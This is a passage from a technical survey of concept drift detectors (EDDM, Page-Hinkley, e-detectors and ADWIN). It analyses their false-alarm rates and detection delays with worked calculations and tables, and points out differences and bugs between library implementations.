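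Comparing with a maximum makes things worse, because the maximum is set by the classifier's luckiest run so far. Suppose a classifier with a steady 10% error rate has had 30 typical distances between errors, so that p' + 2s' is 28.97, and then makes 39 correct predictions before its next error. That distance of 40 raises p' + 2s' to 32.4. Distances of 40 or more occur about once in 61 errors. As more errors arrive, p' + 2s' drifts back towards 28.97, which is less than 90% of 32.4, so EDDM will eventually raise a false alarm.

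The same applies to any lucky stretch. If the maximum ever exceeds 32.2, EDDM will eventually raise a false alarm. If it ends up between 30.5 and 32.2, the ratio settles between 0.90 and 0.95, and the system stays in the warning zone, storing examples for a new model it doesn't need.

EDDM can raise a false alarm even without an unusually high maximum. About four distances in five are shorter than 16, and each of these lowers p' + 2s' slightly, while the occasional long one raises it a lot. After 30 typical distances, a run of 11 distances all shorter than 16 is enough on average to bring the ratio down to 0.90. Any given 11 distances have about an 8% chance of all being this short, and the detector processes many runs of that length.

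If we treat the statistic as a random walk whose steps shrink as errors accumulate, a rough calculation suggests that EDDM raises a false alarm in more than eight out of ten runs on a stationary stream, most of them within the first hundred errors. As with DDM, the reset after each false alarm makes another likely. Results with real learners have been no better, and in 2026 Oda saw EDDM raise false alarms in every stationary run.

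EDDM works better while the classifier is still improving quickly, because the distances between errors grow and the maximum soon rises past any early value that was high by chance. This protection disappears once the classifier levels off.

Noisy data make false alarms more frequent because the risk depends on the number of errors, not the number of examples. A classifier with a 30% error rate reaches 30 errors after about 100 examples, when the standard error of p' + 2s' is still about 21%. False alarms therefore arrive roughly three times as often per thousand examples as they do at a 10% error rate. Khan and Sadaoui name sensitivity to noise as EDDM's weakness, as do Knotek and Pereira. A classifier with a 1% error rate, by contrast, needs about 3,000 examples before EDDM starts testing. This delay does prevent the false alarms that DDM raises after an error-free start.

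On the electricity market data from New South Wales, *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) reports a false positive rate of 1.0 for EDDM with every classifier it was paired with. EDDM also had zero latency, the best possible, but this is weak evidence that it detects drift well, because a detector that is always raising alarms will also raise one when a drift occurs.

EDDM does not specify an expected false-alarm rate. *Mining Drifting Data Streams on a Budget* (2021) calls its thresholds of 0.95 and 0.90 empirical recommendations, and Knotek and Pereira also say they came from experimentation. Neither number corresponds to a confidence level or an ARL0. Ross and colleagues made the same complaint about most drift detectors, but the problem is worse with EDDM because a fixed ratio represents a different strength of statistical evidence after every error. To raise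 an alarm at three standard errors, the threshold would have to tighten as errors accumulate, requiring a fall of about 3.5/√N after N errors, which is 65% after 30 errors and 10% after 1,250.

*Mining Drifting Data Streams on a Budget* uses EDDM's ratio as a continuous signal of how stable the stream is, rather than as a trigger for resetting the classifier. The signal controls how much the classifier may train on its own predicted labels. No single crossing of 0.90 is decisive, although the signal is as noisy as in EDDM.

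### The same name, different code

Published versions of EDDM share the thresholds of 0.95 and 0.90 but differ in other ways, some of which change the results.

Versions of EDDM differ in when they first store the maximum. *Mining Drifting Data Streams on a Budget* describes a maximum registered after at least 30 errors. *R/EDDM.R*, an R translation of scikit-multiflow's code, holds back the alarm until there have been more than 30 errors but starts storing the maximum after about 30 examples. At a 10% error rate that is around the third error, when p' and s' are close to meaningless. The detector therefore has about 27 extra chances to store a maximum that is high only by chance before its first test. Menelaus waits for 30 errors because, according to a comment in its code, it is unclear whether the early period should update the maximum and doing so "seems like a bad idea". *Adapted Early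 Drift Detection Method (EDDM) method*, in the R package heimdall, has separate settings for the minimum number of examples and the minimum number of errors, both 30 by default.

Menelaus has a more serious fault. Updating a standard deviation one error at a time requires a running sum of squared deviations, but Menelaus overwrites that sum with the square root it takes to get the standard deviation. This erases almost all the earlier deviations at each error, so s' depends mainly on the latest distance and shrinks as errors accumulate.

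In the earlier case of 30 typical distances followed by one of 40, the maximum becomes about 21.6, mostly because of that one distance. If the next distance is an ordinary 10, p' + 2s' drops to about 11.8, the ratio is 0.55, and Menelaus raises an alarm at once. Benchmark results for EDDM obtained with this code are therefore weak evidence of how the 2006 method performs.

The input encoding also differs between libraries. In scikit-multiflow, 1 marks an error, but in the version documented in *module change_detection.tornado.eddm* (Haug, 2022), `True` marks a correct prediction. A user who switches libraries without flipping the values will measure the distance between correct predictions. By default, the version Haug documents also does not reset after an alarm, so it keeps using the old maximum after the model has been replaced.

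Even the example in scikit-multiflow's documentation gets the convention backwards. It sets about 500 consecutive entries in a random sequence of 0s and 1s to 0, with a comment that this simulates an increase in the error rate. In the library's definition, 0 is a correct prediction, so the change creates one very long distance between errors. This raises the maximum, and any alarm it causes comes after the errors return to their usual rate.

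Some written descriptions of EDDM also contain mistakes. Knotek and Pereira give s' as √(p'(1 − p')/i), which is DDM's formula with the mean distance in place of the error rate. For a mean distance of 10, the expression under the root is negative, so code that uses this formula will produce an error message or a meaningless number.

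## Page-Hinkley: adding up deviations from the running mean

DDM and EDDM rely on long averages, which slow them down after a long quiet period. The Page-Hinkley test instead adds up how far each result lies above the running average and raises an alarm when the total has grown by a fixed amount. It detects a change faster than either of them after a long quiet period, but can miss one altogether after a short quiet period.

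### From factory inspection to data streams

The test descends from the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. According to the review *The state of cumulative sum sequential changepoint testing 70 years after Page* (2024), earlier procedures used only a small, fixed number of recent observations, while Page's rule used the full history.

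Page's test subtracts a reference value, set slightly above the normal level, from each observation and adds the result to a running total. The total drifts down while the process is normal and climbs after the level rises. The test raises an alarm when the total exceeds its lowest past value by more than a threshold. A program can store just this gap, adding each new difference to it and setting it to zero whenever it would become negative. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) notes that the two forms are equivalent.

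Hinkley (1970), in *Inference about the change-point in a sequence of random variables*, studied the related problem of estimating where in a sequence the distribution changed. One estimate is the lowest point of a cumulative sum, since it falls before the change and rises afterward.

A classifier's normal error rate is usually unknown, so the version for streams replaces Page's fixed reference value with the running mean plus a small allowance. After the T-th prediction since the reset, the detector goes through these steps:

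1. It updates x̄_T, the mean of all entries in the error stream so far, including the latest.
2. It computes m_T = m_(T−1) + x_T − x̄_T − δ, starting from m_0 = 0.
3. It stores M_T, the lowest value that m has reached.
4. If m_T − M_T > λ, it raises the alarm.

At a 10% error rate, an error adds 0.895 to the total and a correct prediction subtracts 0.105. The documentation pages for CapyMOA's *PageHinkley* and scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.PageHinkley*, from two Python libraries for data streams, give the same default settings:

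- δ = 0.005 is the allowance. A rise of less than half a percentage point never builds up a total.
- λ = 50 is the threshold, in units of errors. The classifier has to make about 50 more errors than the running mean would predict.
- α = 0.9999 is a forgetting factor. Before adding each new deviation, the program multiplies the stored gap by α, so old evidence slowly fades.
- Testing starts after 30 examples. On a stream of 0s and 1s this setting has no effect, because each example adds less than 1 and the gap cannot exceed 50 in fewer than 51 examples.

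### The delay after long and short quiet periods

Take the running example without forgetting. On the expected path the gap is zero at the moment of the change, because each earlier example lowered the total by 0.005. After k more predictions the running mean is 0.1 + 0.1k/(n + k), so the next deviation from it is 0.2 minus that amount, or 0.1n/(n + k). Adding up the deviations and subtracting the allowance gives

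gap ≈ 0.1n × ln((n + k)/n) − 0.005k.

| | n = 200 | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples after the change, k | 3,800 | 710 | 530 |
| Sum of deviations | 59.9 | 53.6 | 52.9 |
| Allowance, 0.005k | 19.0 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Gap | 40.9 (its peak) | 50.1 (alarm) | 50.2 (alarm) |

With n = 100,000 the running mean hardly moves, so each example adds about 0.095 to the total and the delay is close to 50/0.095, or about 526 examples. DDM needs 1,936 examples to detect the same change, and EDDM needs 18,600. With n = 1,000 the mean rises towards the new rate while the total is growing, so each example adds less and the delay increases to 710 examples, compared with 239 for DDM and 186 for EDDM.

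If the change comes after only 200 quiet examples, the detector never raises an alarm. The running mean absorbs the change until, 3,800 examples later, each deviation is smaller than δ and the gap starts to shrink. For this change the gap peaks at about 0.205n, where n is the number of quiet examples, so n must be at least 245 for an alarm to occur. Every alarm resets the mean, so a second drift soon after the first can go unnoticed.

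To detect a smaller rise in the error rate, Page-Hinkley needs a longer stable period beforehand. For a rise from 10% to 12%, that period must last about 3,900 examples. After 100,000 stable examples, Page-Hinkley detects this rise in about 3,400 examples, while DDM takes 10,700 and EDDM 130,000. If the error rate rises gradually, the running mean has even more time to rise with it. If the labels reverse after 1,000 examples and the error rate jumps from 10% to 90%, however, Page-Hinkley takes 65 examples to detect the change and DDM takes 24.

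Page-Hinkley can also miss a change if the learner improved beforehand. In the DDM example, where the learner's error rate falls from 40% to 10% and then jumps to 20%, the running mean is 16% at the jump, so the deviations start at only four percentage points. The gap peaks at 48.2 and Page-Hinkley raises no alarm, whereas DDM detects the change after 2,340 examples.

Forgetting slows detection. With α = 0.9999, the delays in the running example rise from 710 and 530 to about 750 and 540. In this calculation, values of α closer to 1 speed up detection, because they shrink the accumulated evidence less and leave the running mean unchanged. The CapyMOA documentation describes the opposite effect, with values closer to 1 typically making the detector react more slowly to abrupt changes. Forgetting also limits how large the gap can grow. At a gap of 50, it removes 0.0001 × 50 = 0.005 per example,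 the same amount as δ. A rise of one percentage point adds only 0.01 per example, so on the expected path the gap approaches 50 but never passes it.

### The same settings give different false-alarm rates

The threshold of 50 excess errors means something different for each classifier, because error streams with different error rates fluctuate by different amounts. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, gives a formula, which he credits to work by Taylor in 1975, for the average time between false alarms in a cumulative sum test on Brownian motion, a continuous random path. Multiplying Page-Hinkley's total by 2δ/σ², where σ² is the variance of one entry, puts it in the form that the formula requires, which gives

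ARL0 ≈ (σ²/(2δ²)) × (e^v − 1 − v), with v = 2δλ/σ².

For a classifier with error rate p, σ² is p(1 − p). At an error rate of 10%, σ² is 0.09, so v = 0.5/0.09 = 5.56 and σ²/(2δ²) = 1,800. The result is 1,800 × (258.7 − 6.56), or about 450,000 examples.

| Error rate | σ² | ARL0 with the default δ and λ, no forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 35 million |
| 10% | 0.09 | 450,000 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 60,000 |
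| 30% | 0.21 | 31,000 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 22,000 |

On a stationary stream of 100,000 examples, a classifier that errs half the time would set off four or five false alarms, and one that errs 10% of the time would usually set off none. The figures for low error rates are somewhat too high, because a few errors close together make the total jump, while a continuous path has no jumps.

The formula also treats the mean as known, while the detector estimates it. This has little effect on false alarms. If the errors are independent and the error rate is constant, the deviations x_t − x̄_t are uncorrelated and have variance σ²(t − 1)/t, so their sum fluctuates almost exactly like a sum of deviations from the true mean. Estimating the mean does impair detection, as the case of n = 200 shows.

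Forgetting makes false alarms rarer. When the Brownian calculation includes it, ARL0 rises to roughly 3.4 million at a 10% error rate, but only to 36,000 at 50%.

Boracchi (2024) writes in *Change Detection fundamentals and applications to learning in nonstationary environments* that a good change detector comes with a table or formula giving the threshold for a desired ARL0, and that this threshold can depend on the distribution of the data. For Page-Hinkley, this means choosing λ from the classifier's error rate. To match the ARL0 of 450,000 for a classifier with a 10% error rate, λ must be about 114 at a 50% error rate and only about 10 at 1%.

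The default is a poor choice for very accurate classifiers. If the error rate doubles from 1% to 2% after 100,000 examples, the alarm comes about 2,000 examples later with λ = 10 and no forgetting. With λ = 50 it takes about 11,200, and with the default forgetting factor as well, the alarm never comes if the statistic follows its expected path. Raising λ to avoid false alarms can also make the detector miss drifts. Oda found that the lowest threshold with no false alarms on stationary streams missed every drift on another artificial stream.

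An example in CapyMOA's documentation appears to include a false alarm. It feeds the detector about 1,000 random 0s and 1s followed by about 1,000 random whole numbers from 4 to 7, so the distribution changes only once, but the printed output lists alarms at positions 1014 and 1685. The numbers from 4 to 7 have a variance of 1.25, five times the largest possible variance of an error stream. The formula gives an ARL0 of about 2,300 for them, so a second alarm 671 examples after the first is unsurprising.

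### One direction, no warning level, different code

Page-Hinkley as defined above detects only increases, which suits an error stream. irithyll-core, a Rust package, runs a second sum for decreases and raises an alarm when either sum crosses the threshold. On an error stream, the second sum raises alarms when the learner improves. If the error rate falls from 40% to 10% after 200 examples, the second sum passes the threshold of 50 about 270 examples later, and a system that retrains after every alarm would discard the improved model.

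The test has no warning level either. According to the scikit-multiflow page, its version signals only changes, so a system gets no signal to start storing examples for a new model. A designer could store examples from the last point where the gap was zero. On the expected path, that point is the change itself, and the store would contain only the new concept. With random errors, the gap is seldom zero. At a 10% error rate, it averages about σ²/(2δ) = 9 over a long quiet period, and it was last zero about 1,800 examples earlier on average. Most of the stored examples would then come from the old concept. Because the gap is usually above zero when the change comes, the average delay in the long case falls from 530 examples to about 430.

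A second, lower threshold on the gap would work as a warning level, but the designer would have to choose it, and none of these libraries supplies one.

Implementations also differ in ways that change the results. *Page-Hinkley Test for Change Detection*, an R translation of scikit-multiflow's code, applies the forgetting factor α only to the stored gap, although scikit-multiflow's documentation describes α as weighting the observed value and the mean. It also always resets after an alarm, whereas the version documented in Haug (2022), *module change_detection.tornado.page_hinkley*, has the usual defaults and, like the same package's EDDM, resets only if the user asks for it.

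Menelaus differs most because it has no forgetting factor, sets δ to 0.01, and multiplies its threshold of 20 by the running mean. For a classifier with 10% errors, this puts the alarm line at 2 instead of 50, and three errors within eight predictions are enough to cross it. That happens by chance at least about once every hundred examples. At a 1% error rate the line is 0.2, so a single error after the first 30 examples usually sets off an alarm. The developers describe the class as a detector for Gaussian signals and suggest setting the threshold from the window size, so the defaults probably weren't meant for error streams.

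### What the best possible test would do

If the designer knows the distributions before and after the change, and the observations are independent, no test with the same ARL0 has a shorter worst-case average delay than Page's original test. None of the other rules described so far has this property. Moustakides credits the proof to his own 1986 paper and to Ritov in 1990. The worst case is taken over both the time of the change and the observations before it, so the measure allows for a change that depends on what has already happened. Some statisticians call this too pessimistic, but Moustakides argues that it suits applications where the observations carry information about what triggers the change. Spam filtering is an example, because spammers change their wording when the filter catches them.

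The optimal test adds up the logarithm of each observation's likelihood ratio, which is its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. For a change from 10% to 20% errors, an error adds ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693 and a correct prediction adds ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118. Dividing both by 0.811 gives x − 0.145, where x is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. The optimal test is therefore Page-Hinkley with a known mean of 0.1 and a δ of 0.045, nine times the default. A δ of 0.005 is about right for a rise from 10% to 11%.

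The threshold is also easy to set. Raising an alarm when the sum reaches ln A guarantees an ARL0 of at least A. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) proves a more general form of this result. For an ARL0 of 450,000, the sum must reach 13.0, which corresponds to a λ of 16. After the change, each prediction adds 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 = 0.044 on average, so the delay is about 290 examples, however long the quiet period was. Page-Hinkley with its default settings needs 530 in the long case.

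On a real error stream, several of the conditions fail:

- The designer seldom knows the old error rate. Page-Hinkley estimates it from the stream, which is why the mean can absorb the change.
- Nobody knows the new error rate in advance, and a δ chosen for one size of change is wrong for others.
- The base learner usually keeps learning, so the error rate before the change is not constant.
- Errors may depend on one another.

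Copying the optimal settings into Page-Hinkley does not solve the first problem. With δ = 0.045, λ = 16 and a running mean, the delay for the change from 10% to 20% is about 290 examples when n = 100,000 and about 415 when n = 1,000. Both delays are shorter than with the defaults, but the larger δ lets the mean absorb a change more easily, so an alarm follows only if the quiet period lasts at least about 640 examples, up from 245.

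### E-detectors: a guarantee with fewer assumptions

Shin and colleagues keep the structure of Page's test but don't require the designer to know the exact distributions. Their method is easiest to understand as gambling. A bettor starts with one unit of money and bets on an error before each prediction. An error doubles the money, and a correct prediction multiplies it by 8/9. If the error rate is 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain, whatever rule he uses to decide when to stop. At a 20% error rate the average factor is 1.11, and the money tends to grow. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the error rate has risen. The factors 2 and 8/9 are the likelihood ratios of the optimal test.

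An e-detector lets a new bettor join with one unit at every prediction, because the change could come at any time. It can track the total of all the fortunes, which is updated by adding 1 and multiplying by the latest factor. If there is no change, the expected total at any stopping time, even one chosen by looking at the data, is at most the expected number of predictions, since each prediction brought in one unit. If the detector raises an alarm when the total reaches A, the average number of predictions before a false alarm is therefore at least A, and no simulation is needed to show this. Tracking the largest fortune instead gives Page's test.

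The result requires only that, given everything that has happened so far, the chance of an error on the next prediction never exceeds 10%. The errors don't have to be independent, and the error rate can vary within that limit. A learner that is still improving meets the requirement once its chance of error is below 10%. A stream in which errors come in bursts may not, because the chance of an error right after another can be far above the average.

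For an ARL0 of at least 450,000, the total crosses its threshold about 220 examples after a change from 10% to 20%, if its logarithm grows at the average rate. Shin and colleagues recommend the total when both versions must use A as the threshold, because the total is never smaller than the largest fortune, so it reaches A sooner.

The guarantee depends on setting the limit correctly. If the designer allows a margin and sets it at 12%, the delay grows from about 220 examples to 360. If the limit is 10% but the classifier's true error rate is 15%, the bettors win on average even without drift, and a false alarm comes after about 1,900 examples. An e-detector therefore removes the need to estimate the old rate from the stream only if the designer can name a ceiling for it, perhaps because the application already has a maximum acceptable error rate.

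The designer doesn't need to know the size of the change. Each starting unit can be split among several bettors who expect different new error rates, and the average of their fortunes has the same guarantee. With ten bettors, the average is at least a tenth of the best one's fortune, so the detector needs at most ln 10/0.044, or about 50, more examples than if it had bet on the best of the ten from the start. According to the review *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the number of bettors required depends on the threshold and on the gap between the old and new distributions.

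Shin and colleagues tried the method on the score differences of the basketball team Cleveland Cavaliers from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no game ended with a difference above 80 points and that the team's average difference was at most −1 before the change. With an ARL0 of at least 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team. The example illustrates how little the designer has to specify, but it is weak evidence of how quickly the method detects a change, because Shin and colleagues chose it after the fact.

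A stricter version limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the stream. The bettors' starting amounts must then add up to no more than one unit, so later bettors start with very little, and the delay grows with the logarithm of the quiet period. If the j-th bettor starts with 1/(j(j + 1)) and the false-alarm risk is 5% for the whole stream, detection in the running example takes about 380 examples when n = 1,000 and about 590 when n = 100,000. These delays are comparable to the 710 and 530 examples that Page-Hinkley takes with its default settings. Page-Hinkley has no such guarantee, but it does not require the old rate of 10% as an input.

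Oda compared a betting test with repeated ordinary tests in a monitor that compares windows of inputs and labels and does not use the error stream. The betting test took 20% longer to detect drift and raised no false alarms. Its guarantee covers a single stretch of monitoring. The system resets after each alarm, and the risk of a false alarm starts again, so a system that must limit false alarms over its whole lifetime has to divide its 5% false-alarm allowance among all the restarts.

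## ADWIN: comparing the old and new parts of a window that resizes itself

ADWIN compares the older and newer parts of its window of recent results, and it raises an alarm whenever it drops old results. Page-Hinkley instead compares new errors with a running mean that the change can raise, and an e-detector needs an upper limit on the old error rate. ADWIN avoids both problems. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published it in 2007 in *Learning from Time-Changing Data with Adaptive Windowing*.

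Users of a detector with a fixed window must choose between a long window, which gives a steady average, and a short one, which reacts quickly. *Dealing with Change*, a chapter of the textbook on the data-stream software MOA, explains that ADWIN avoids this choice by testing for change at many scales at once. The window grows by one result at a time until ADWIN detects a change, then shrinks. Its average also continuously estimates the current error rate.

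### The loop and its threshold

After each prediction, ADWIN goes through these steps:

1. It adds the new 0 or 1 to the window.
2. It considers every split of the window into an older part with n0 results and a newer part with n1 results, and computes the average of each part.
3. If the two averages differ by eps_cut or more at any split, it drops the oldest result and returns to step 2.
4. When no split shows such a difference, it stops and waits for the next prediction.

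The threshold eps_cut has to be large when either part is small, because averages of small samples are unreliable. ADWIN accounts for this with m = 1/(1/n0 + 1/n1), which works like a combined sample size. With 1,000 older results and 100 newer ones, m is 90.9. Even if the older part were infinitely long, m would be only 100, so m depends mostly on the smaller part.

The user sets δ, the accepted risk of a false alarm at any one step. A window of n results has n − 1 splits, and each is a separate chance of a false alarm, so ADWIN gives each split a smaller risk, δ' = δ/n. The threshold is then

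eps_cut = √(ln(4/δ')/(2m)).

ADWIN's bound on false alarms comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which HDDM_A also uses. If the true average is the same throughout the window, the averages of the two parts of a given split differ by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). Setting ε to eps_cut makes this bound δ'/2, and the sum over all the splits is less than δ.

As with HDDM_A, this threshold is much wider than necessary for an accurate classifier, whose errors vary little. For practical use, Bifet and Gavaldà give a second form:

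eps_cut = √((2/m) × σ² × ln(2/δ')) + (2/(3m)) × ln(2/δ'),

where σ² is the variance of the results in the window and δ' is now δ/ln n. The second term widens the threshold for small samples. Dividing by ln n is more lenient than dividing by n. It makes some sense because neighbouring splits share nearly all their data, so n tests carry much less risk than n independent ones.

### What the two guarantees cover

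Bifet and Gavaldà prove two statements about the Hoeffding form, and both apply to a single time step:

- If the true average has been constant throughout the window, the probability that ADWIN shrinks the window at this step is at most δ.
- If the true averages of the older and newer parts differ by more than 2 eps_cut at some split, ADWIN shrinks the window to the newer part, or further, with probability at least 1 − δ.

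The false-alarm guarantee is weak over a whole stream. With δ = 0.002 and a test after every example, it would allow up to 200 false alarms in 100,000 examples. In practice there are far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

The detection guarantee is also loose. In the running example, the difference exceeds 2 eps_cut only about 4,000 predictions after the change when n = 100,000, and never exceeds it when n = 1,000.

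Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, found a gap in the proof, which treats the window's length as fixed even though it depends on the data. A window reaches 5,000 results only if no earlier test cut it, so its contents are not a plain random sample.

Neither guarantee covers the practical threshold, which relies on a normal approximation, estimates the variance from the window and uses δ/ln n. Menelaus offers a "conservative" option for users who want rigorous guarantees, but the theorem doesn't cover it either, because it uses the Hoeffding formula with δ/ln n where the theorem requires δ/n.

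### Why a long past does not slow ADWIN

If errors arrive at exactly their expected rates, the split at the moment of the change has the largest gap relative to its threshold. The error rate averages 10% in the older part and 20% in the newer part, so ADWIN raises the alarm when eps_cut for that split falls to 0.1. The table below gives the resulting delays for δ = 0.002 and a test after every example, along with those of Page-Hinkley and DDM for comparison.

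| Examples after the change | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ADWIN, practical threshold | 450 | 280 |
| ADWIN, Hoeffding threshold | 4,200 | 970 |
| Page-Hinkley, default settings | 710 | 530 |
| DDM | 239 | 1,936 |

In the long case, 281 examples after the change, 1/m is 0.00357, the window's variance is 0.0902 and ln(2/δ') is 9.35. The two terms of the practical threshold are then 0.0776 and 0.0222, which add up to just under 0.1. At the same point in the short case, the threshold is higher, at 0.120, because the older average comes from only 1,000 results and the new errors have already raised the window's variance.

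When ADWIN splits the window at the point where the change began, it doesn't average the new errors with the old results, as DDM does. It uses the old results only as a reference, which becomes more precise as it gets longer. The only drawback of a longer past is a slightly stricter δ'. With a quiet period of a million examples, the delay is about 285 examples instead of 280.

ADWIN has more trouble detecting a change after a short quiet period. After 500 quiet examples, it needs about 1,350 more to detect the jump to 20%, and after fewer than about 415 it never raises an alarm on the expected path. Page-Hinkley can detect the jump after 245 quiet examples. Small changes are also hard for ADWIN. After 100,000 quiet examples, it needs about 5,100 more to detect a rise from 10% to 12%, which is about half as many as DDM needs but more than Page-Hinkley's 3,400. After 1,000 quiet examples, ADWIN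 misses the rise.

When the labels reverse and the error rate goes from 10% to 90%, ADWIN needs only about 14 examples, compared with 24 for DDM.

### ADWIN2: buckets instead of single results

The loop as described stores every result and tests every split, so a window of 100,000 results needs 99,999 comparisons per example. Bifet and Gavaldà call this version ADWIN0 and recommend a more efficient one, ADWIN2, which libraries implement under the name ADWIN. ADWIN2 groups the results into buckets, keeps only totals for each bucket, and tests only the splits between buckets.

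For a stream of 0s and 1s, the number of 1s in a bucket is always a power of two. The paper's example has 14 results and allows at most two buckets of each size:

| Results, oldest first | 1010101 | 101 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of 1s | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Length | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the next result is another 1. It gets its own bucket, which makes three buckets with a single 1, so ADWIN2 merges the two oldest of them into a bucket with two 1s. Now three buckets have two 1s each, so ADWIN2 merges the two oldest of those, 101 and 11, into one with four 1s and a length of five. The window then has four buckets, which hold 4, 4, 2 and 1 errors.

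When a test detects a difference, ADWIN2 drops the whole oldest bucket and tests again. It stores the exact number of 1s in each bucket, so the totals stay correct.

Menelaus counts all results towards a bucket's size, including the 0s, so the same 14 results would form buckets of 4, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1. It allows five buckets of each size and stores each bucket's total and variance. A window of 100,000 results then needs about 65 buckets, and ADWIN2 makes about 64 comparisons where ADWIN0 would make 99,999. Memory and the number of cut points grow with the logarithm of the window length. *Detecting concept change in dynamic data streams* (Pears, Sakthithasan and Koh, 2014) measured 2.8 kilobytes of memory use after 200,000 stationary examples.

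The drawback is that ADWIN2 can cut the window only between buckets. Recent buckets are short and old ones are long, so the possible cuts are close together near the present and far apart in the past. In the long case of the running example, the change is 280 results back when the alarm is due, and the buckets there hold 32 or 64 results. The change may fall in the middle of a bucket, which can delay the alarm by a few dozen examples.

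### Old results outlast the alarm

After an ADWIN alarm, the window may still contain results from the old concept. ADWIN stops dropping results as soon as no split shows a significant difference, and each drop shortens the older part of the window, which makes any remaining difference harder to detect.

On the expected path, the number of old results left in the window depends only on how many new ones have arrived. Up to about 7,400 old results remain after 288 new examples, 1,000 after 450, and 500 after 1,350. About 415 never leave, because ADWIN cannot distinguish such a small group from the rest. The window's average therefore lags behind the true error rate of 20%, at about 13% after 450 new examples and 17% after 1,350.

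This affects any system that retrains on the contents of the window. Menelaus reports the window's first and last positions as the range of recommended training data. In the long case, that range at the first alarm would contain several thousand examples of the old concept and fewer than 300 of the new one.

Old results left in the window may also explain why ADWIN raises several alarms for one change. Pears and colleagues generated 100,000 results with an error rate of 1%, followed by 100,000 with a higher rate. When the rate rose to 4%, ADWIN raised its first alarm about 600 examples after the change and six more over the next 1,100. When it rose to 83%, ADWIN raised two alarms, both within 64 examples. The researchers count the later alarms as false and attribute them to the uneven lengths of the buckets, but the remaining old results are a simpler explanation. As new results accumulate,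 ADWIN can detect the same change again by comparing them with the smaller set of old ones. It drops the old results sooner after a larger change, which fits the shorter series of alarms at 83%.

On either explanation, a system that rebuilds its model at every alarm would have rebuilt it seven times within about 1,700 examples of a single drift. One remedy is to empty the window after the first alarm. Komiyama and colleagues do this in their algorithm because the part that ADWIN would keep can include results from before the change. The detector then needs several hundred new results before it can detect another change of the same size.

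Implementations also differ in how much they drop at once. Komiyama and colleagues describe ADWIN as discarding everything before the split that triggered the alarm, which in the expected case would leave only new results. According to MOA, dropping at most one bucket per example gives slightly fewer false alarms. This removes data from the old concept more slowly.

### False alarms on stationary streams

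Bifet and Gavaldà measured false alarms on 100,000 random bits with a constant error rate. At an error rate of 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the false-positive rate was 0.0012, about one-fortieth of the theorem's upper bound. That is still about one false alarm every 830 examples, or 1,200 a day for a service that makes a million predictions daily. *Characterizing Drifts for Proactive Drift Detection in Data Streams* (Chen, 2016) gives a similar example, in which a false-alarm rate of 1% on 1,000 examples a day produces about ten false alarms daily.

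Pears and colleagues ran a similar test on 200,000 bits, with δ = 0.1 and 100 runs for each error rate. ADWIN tested for a cut only once every 32 examples. The table gives the average number of false alarms per run for ADWIN, Page-Hinkley (λ = 10, δ = 0.02) and SeqDrift2, the researchers' own detector.

| Error rate | ADWIN | SeqDrift2 | Page-Hinkley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 10% | 4.14 | 1.23 | 26.96 |
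| 30% | 5.53 | 1.15 | 189.95 |
| 50% | 6.29 | 1.02 | 252.02 |

At an error rate of 50%, ADWIN raised one false alarm per 32,000 examples, although δ was twice as high as in the 2007 test that gave one per 830. Most of the difference is probably because ADWIN tested for change only once every 32 examples.

With these settings, the ARL0 formula for Page-Hinkley predicts 200 false alarms at an error rate of 30% and 272 at 50%, close to the measured figures in its column. ADWIN's false alarms increase far less than Page-Hinkley's as the error rate rises, because ADWIN adjusts its threshold to the variance in the window.

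ADWIN's false alarms increase somewhat as the error rate rises towards 50%, because the second term of the practical threshold does not depend on the variance. That term therefore adds a larger safety margin, relative to the standard error, when the variance is small. With 280 new results, a long past and δ = 0.002, the threshold equals about eight standard errors of the difference at a 1% error rate, 5.6 at 10% and 5.1 at 50%.

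Pears and colleagues say that ADWIN has more false alarms than SeqDrift2. The number of comparisons is a likelier cause than the one they give, which is that ADWIN's compressed buckets make the averages imprecise. Each bucket stores its exact total, so compression limits where ADWIN can cut but doesn't distort the averages. ADWIN compares dozens of splits at every test, whereas SeqDrift2 collects new results in blocks of 200 and compares each block once with a random sample of earlier results. When the researchers restricted ADWIN to a single cut point, its false alarms fell considerably and its detection delay rose sharply.

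The same paper reports that ADWIN is vulnerable to noise. In a test that added short spikes to a stream with a 1% error rate, ADWIN raised 0.27 alarms per run at the highest noise level, while SeqDrift2 raised none. This is a minor weakness, and SeqDrift2's lower sensitivity also made it miss a permanent rise from 1% to 2% that ADWIN detected.

Raising δ shortens the detection delay at the risk of more false alarms, but the delay depends on δ only through its logarithm. Increasing δ from 0.002 to 0.05 cuts the delay in the long case from 280 examples to about 185.

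### The cost of testing, and faster versions

DDM and Page-Hinkley do a fixed amount of arithmetic per example, while ADWIN's work grows with the logarithm of its window length. In timings by Pears and colleagues, ADWIN took about five times as long as Page-Hinkley on streams of 10,000 examples and thirteen times as long on the longest streams, even though it tested for drift only every 32 examples.

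Nearly all of this work is testing. Grulich, Saitenmacher and colleagues, in *Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing*, profiled the original code and found that 97.8% of the running time went into cut checks. Adding results and merging buckets took the other 2.2%. They tried several ways to speed it up:

- A cleaner sequential version, which moves less data around in memory, was five times as fast as the original.
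- Half-Cut ADWIN uses two threads, one starting from the oldest bucket and the other from the newest, which meet in the middle. It was ten times as fast as the original.
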